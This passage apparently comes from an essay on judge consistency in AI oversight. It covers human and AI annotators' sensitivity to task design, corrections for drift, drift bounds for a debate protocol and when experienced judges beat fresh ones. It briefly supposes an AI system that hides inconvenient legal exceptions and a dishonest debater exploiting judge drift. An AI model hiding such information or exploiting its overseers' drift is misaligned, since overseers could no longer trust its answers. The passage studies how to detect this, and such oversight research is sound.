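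People are sensitive to design too. Across the five versions of the task in Kern and colleagues' experiment, the share of tweets that people labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and the share labelled hateful 2.7 points. Across the six AI designs that didn't ask for confidence, the standard deviations were 4.6 and 5.1 points, 1.4 and 1.9 times as large. But people and models got different sets of designs, and five versions are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. By a standard calculation, the true human standard deviations could be nearly three times as large as the measured ones, which would make them larger than the AI ones.

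The difference in direction is harder to dismiss. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the share that models called offensive by 2.7 points. Designers who have carefully tested a task on people may therefore get different results with an AI judge.

Batching can bring back the influence of neighbouring items. Showing six tweets per call saves money, but it lowered the share labelled offensive by an average of 5.9 points. Either the change of format or the other tweets in the batch may have caused the drop. Each tweet had the same neighbours in every run, so the high agreement between runs doesn't rule out their influence. Designers who want separate judgments should make separate calls. They should also record the model version, since Reiter and colleagues warn that a provider can change a model without changing its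 name.

A human expert can be much less repeatable. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert, who had devised the labels, did this three times at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert's labels agreed across the three sessions at only 0.17 to 0.29, while three AI models scored between 0.50 and 0.85 across fresh sessions. The models' sessions ran at almost the same time, so the gap partly reflects the time between the expert's sessions. The study also had only one human reader. But the expert placed the segment boundaries much more consistently, at 0.47 to 0.73, so a person's state can affect one part of a task far more than another.

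Repeatable answers aren't necessarily right. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, the models' median agreement with the human majority was only 0.54. If a scheme is meant to find out what people would conclude, an AI judge needs to be checked against people, whose state affects the checks.

### Allowing for state in the calculations

Designers can record when each judgment took place and estimate how judgments change with position, instead of trying to remove drift. If each judge sees the items in a separate random order, the starting point of a line fitted to the answers by position estimates what a rested judge would have said. For the reviewers whose pass rate climbs from 60 to 70 percent, that starting point converges on 60 percent, while the plain average converges on 65.

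The correction makes the estimate less precise. When positions are spread evenly through a session, the estimated starting point has about four times the variance of the plain average. With 10,000 judgments, the typical error of the corrected estimate is still only about one point. With fewer than about 270, the correction adds more error than the 5-point bias it removes. The correction is also wrong if the judges were improving with practice.

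Theorists could also weaken the assumption. Suppose that, whatever happened before, a judge's chance of saying yes to a query stays within δ of a rested judge's. The earlier bound for drifting judges then implies that the share of yeses in n answers is within δ + ε of the rested rate, with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−2nε²).

This leads to a rough condition for the 2023 debate protocol, which is a sketch rather than a published theorem. An honest debater states the rested judge's probability, so the tolerance has to be greater than δ or the debater will lose challenges unfairly. A dishonest debater can then be wrong by up to the tolerance plus δ, or a little over 2δ, at every step. As before, the total effect on the final answer has to stay below 1/6, which gives

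2Kδ < 1/6, or δ < 1/(12K)

K is the computation's sensitivity to small changes in the judge. The limit on drift is 8.3 percentage points when K is 1 and 0.83 points when K is 10. The 2.8-point drift estimated for the hate-speech labels is within the limit only if K is below about 3.

Finding δ is the hard part, because δ has to cover the worst state that a debater can bring about. The experiments on people that UK AISI has called for could help. In one version, researchers would pay a team to choose the earlier items or arguments that most change judges' answers to a fixed set of queries. This would give only a lower limit on δ, since a cleverer team might change the answers more.

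### The value of an experienced judge

All of these remedies treat the fresh answer as the standard, but experience can make people better judges. When Markiewicz and colleagues had annotators label the same dialogues before and after two weeks of practice, the psychologists and communication experts listed more possible consequences of the manipulation they saw, up from 2.28 per dialogue to 3.27. The other annotators barely changed, from 2.45 to 2.51. Longer lists aren't always better, but the increase suggests that practice helped the experts notice more. Replacing judges after every query would have prevented that.

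Experience may also make people's standards more alike. When two annotators in Gailit and colleagues' Estonian study rated texts a second time, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own earlier ones. Much of this agreement may result from choosing texts on which the annotators had disagreed, since unusually large disagreements tend to shrink on a second try, but a shared standard could plausibly explain part of it.

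Memory also helps a judge treat similar cases alike. A stateless reviewer who passes a borderline answer 60 percent of the time will give two identical answers different verdicts 48 percent of the time. A reviewer who remembers the first verdict can repeat it. The repeated verdict may be wrong, but its recipients can predict it and appeal against the rule behind it.

The strongest reason to keep memory in oversight is that some problems are visible only across many queries. Suppose a careful AI system leaves out a legal exception in 5 percent of its answers, and a system that has learned to hide inconvenient exceptions does so in 20 percent. One omission is easy to excuse, but 4 omissions in 20 answers are about 16 times as likely from the second system. A database could count omissions if someone had already thought to record them, but a person who has read all 20 answers may notice the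 pattern even if nobody had thought to look for it.

The right kind of judge therefore depends on what the judgment is for.

| Purpose | Better judge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a stated probability in debate | Fresh | The protocol defines the answer without any history |
| Tracking an AI system's pass rate over months | Fresh, with the same training each time | A change in the judges would look like a change in the system |
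| Testing whether AI suggestions mislead reviewers | Fresh, with no suggestion shown | The comparison needs an answer that the AI hasn't influenced |
| Applying detailed rules to unusual cases | Experienced | Expertise and consistency matter more than independence |
| Investigating one agent's behaviour over weeks | Experienced | The evidence may lie in a pattern across many actions |

Labelling data for a reward model needs both experienced raters and newcomers. The experienced raters can apply the guidelines, while newcomers with the same training judge a random sample of the same items. If the two groups disagree, the experienced raters may have drifted from the guidelines, or the newcomers may have missed something that takes practice to see.
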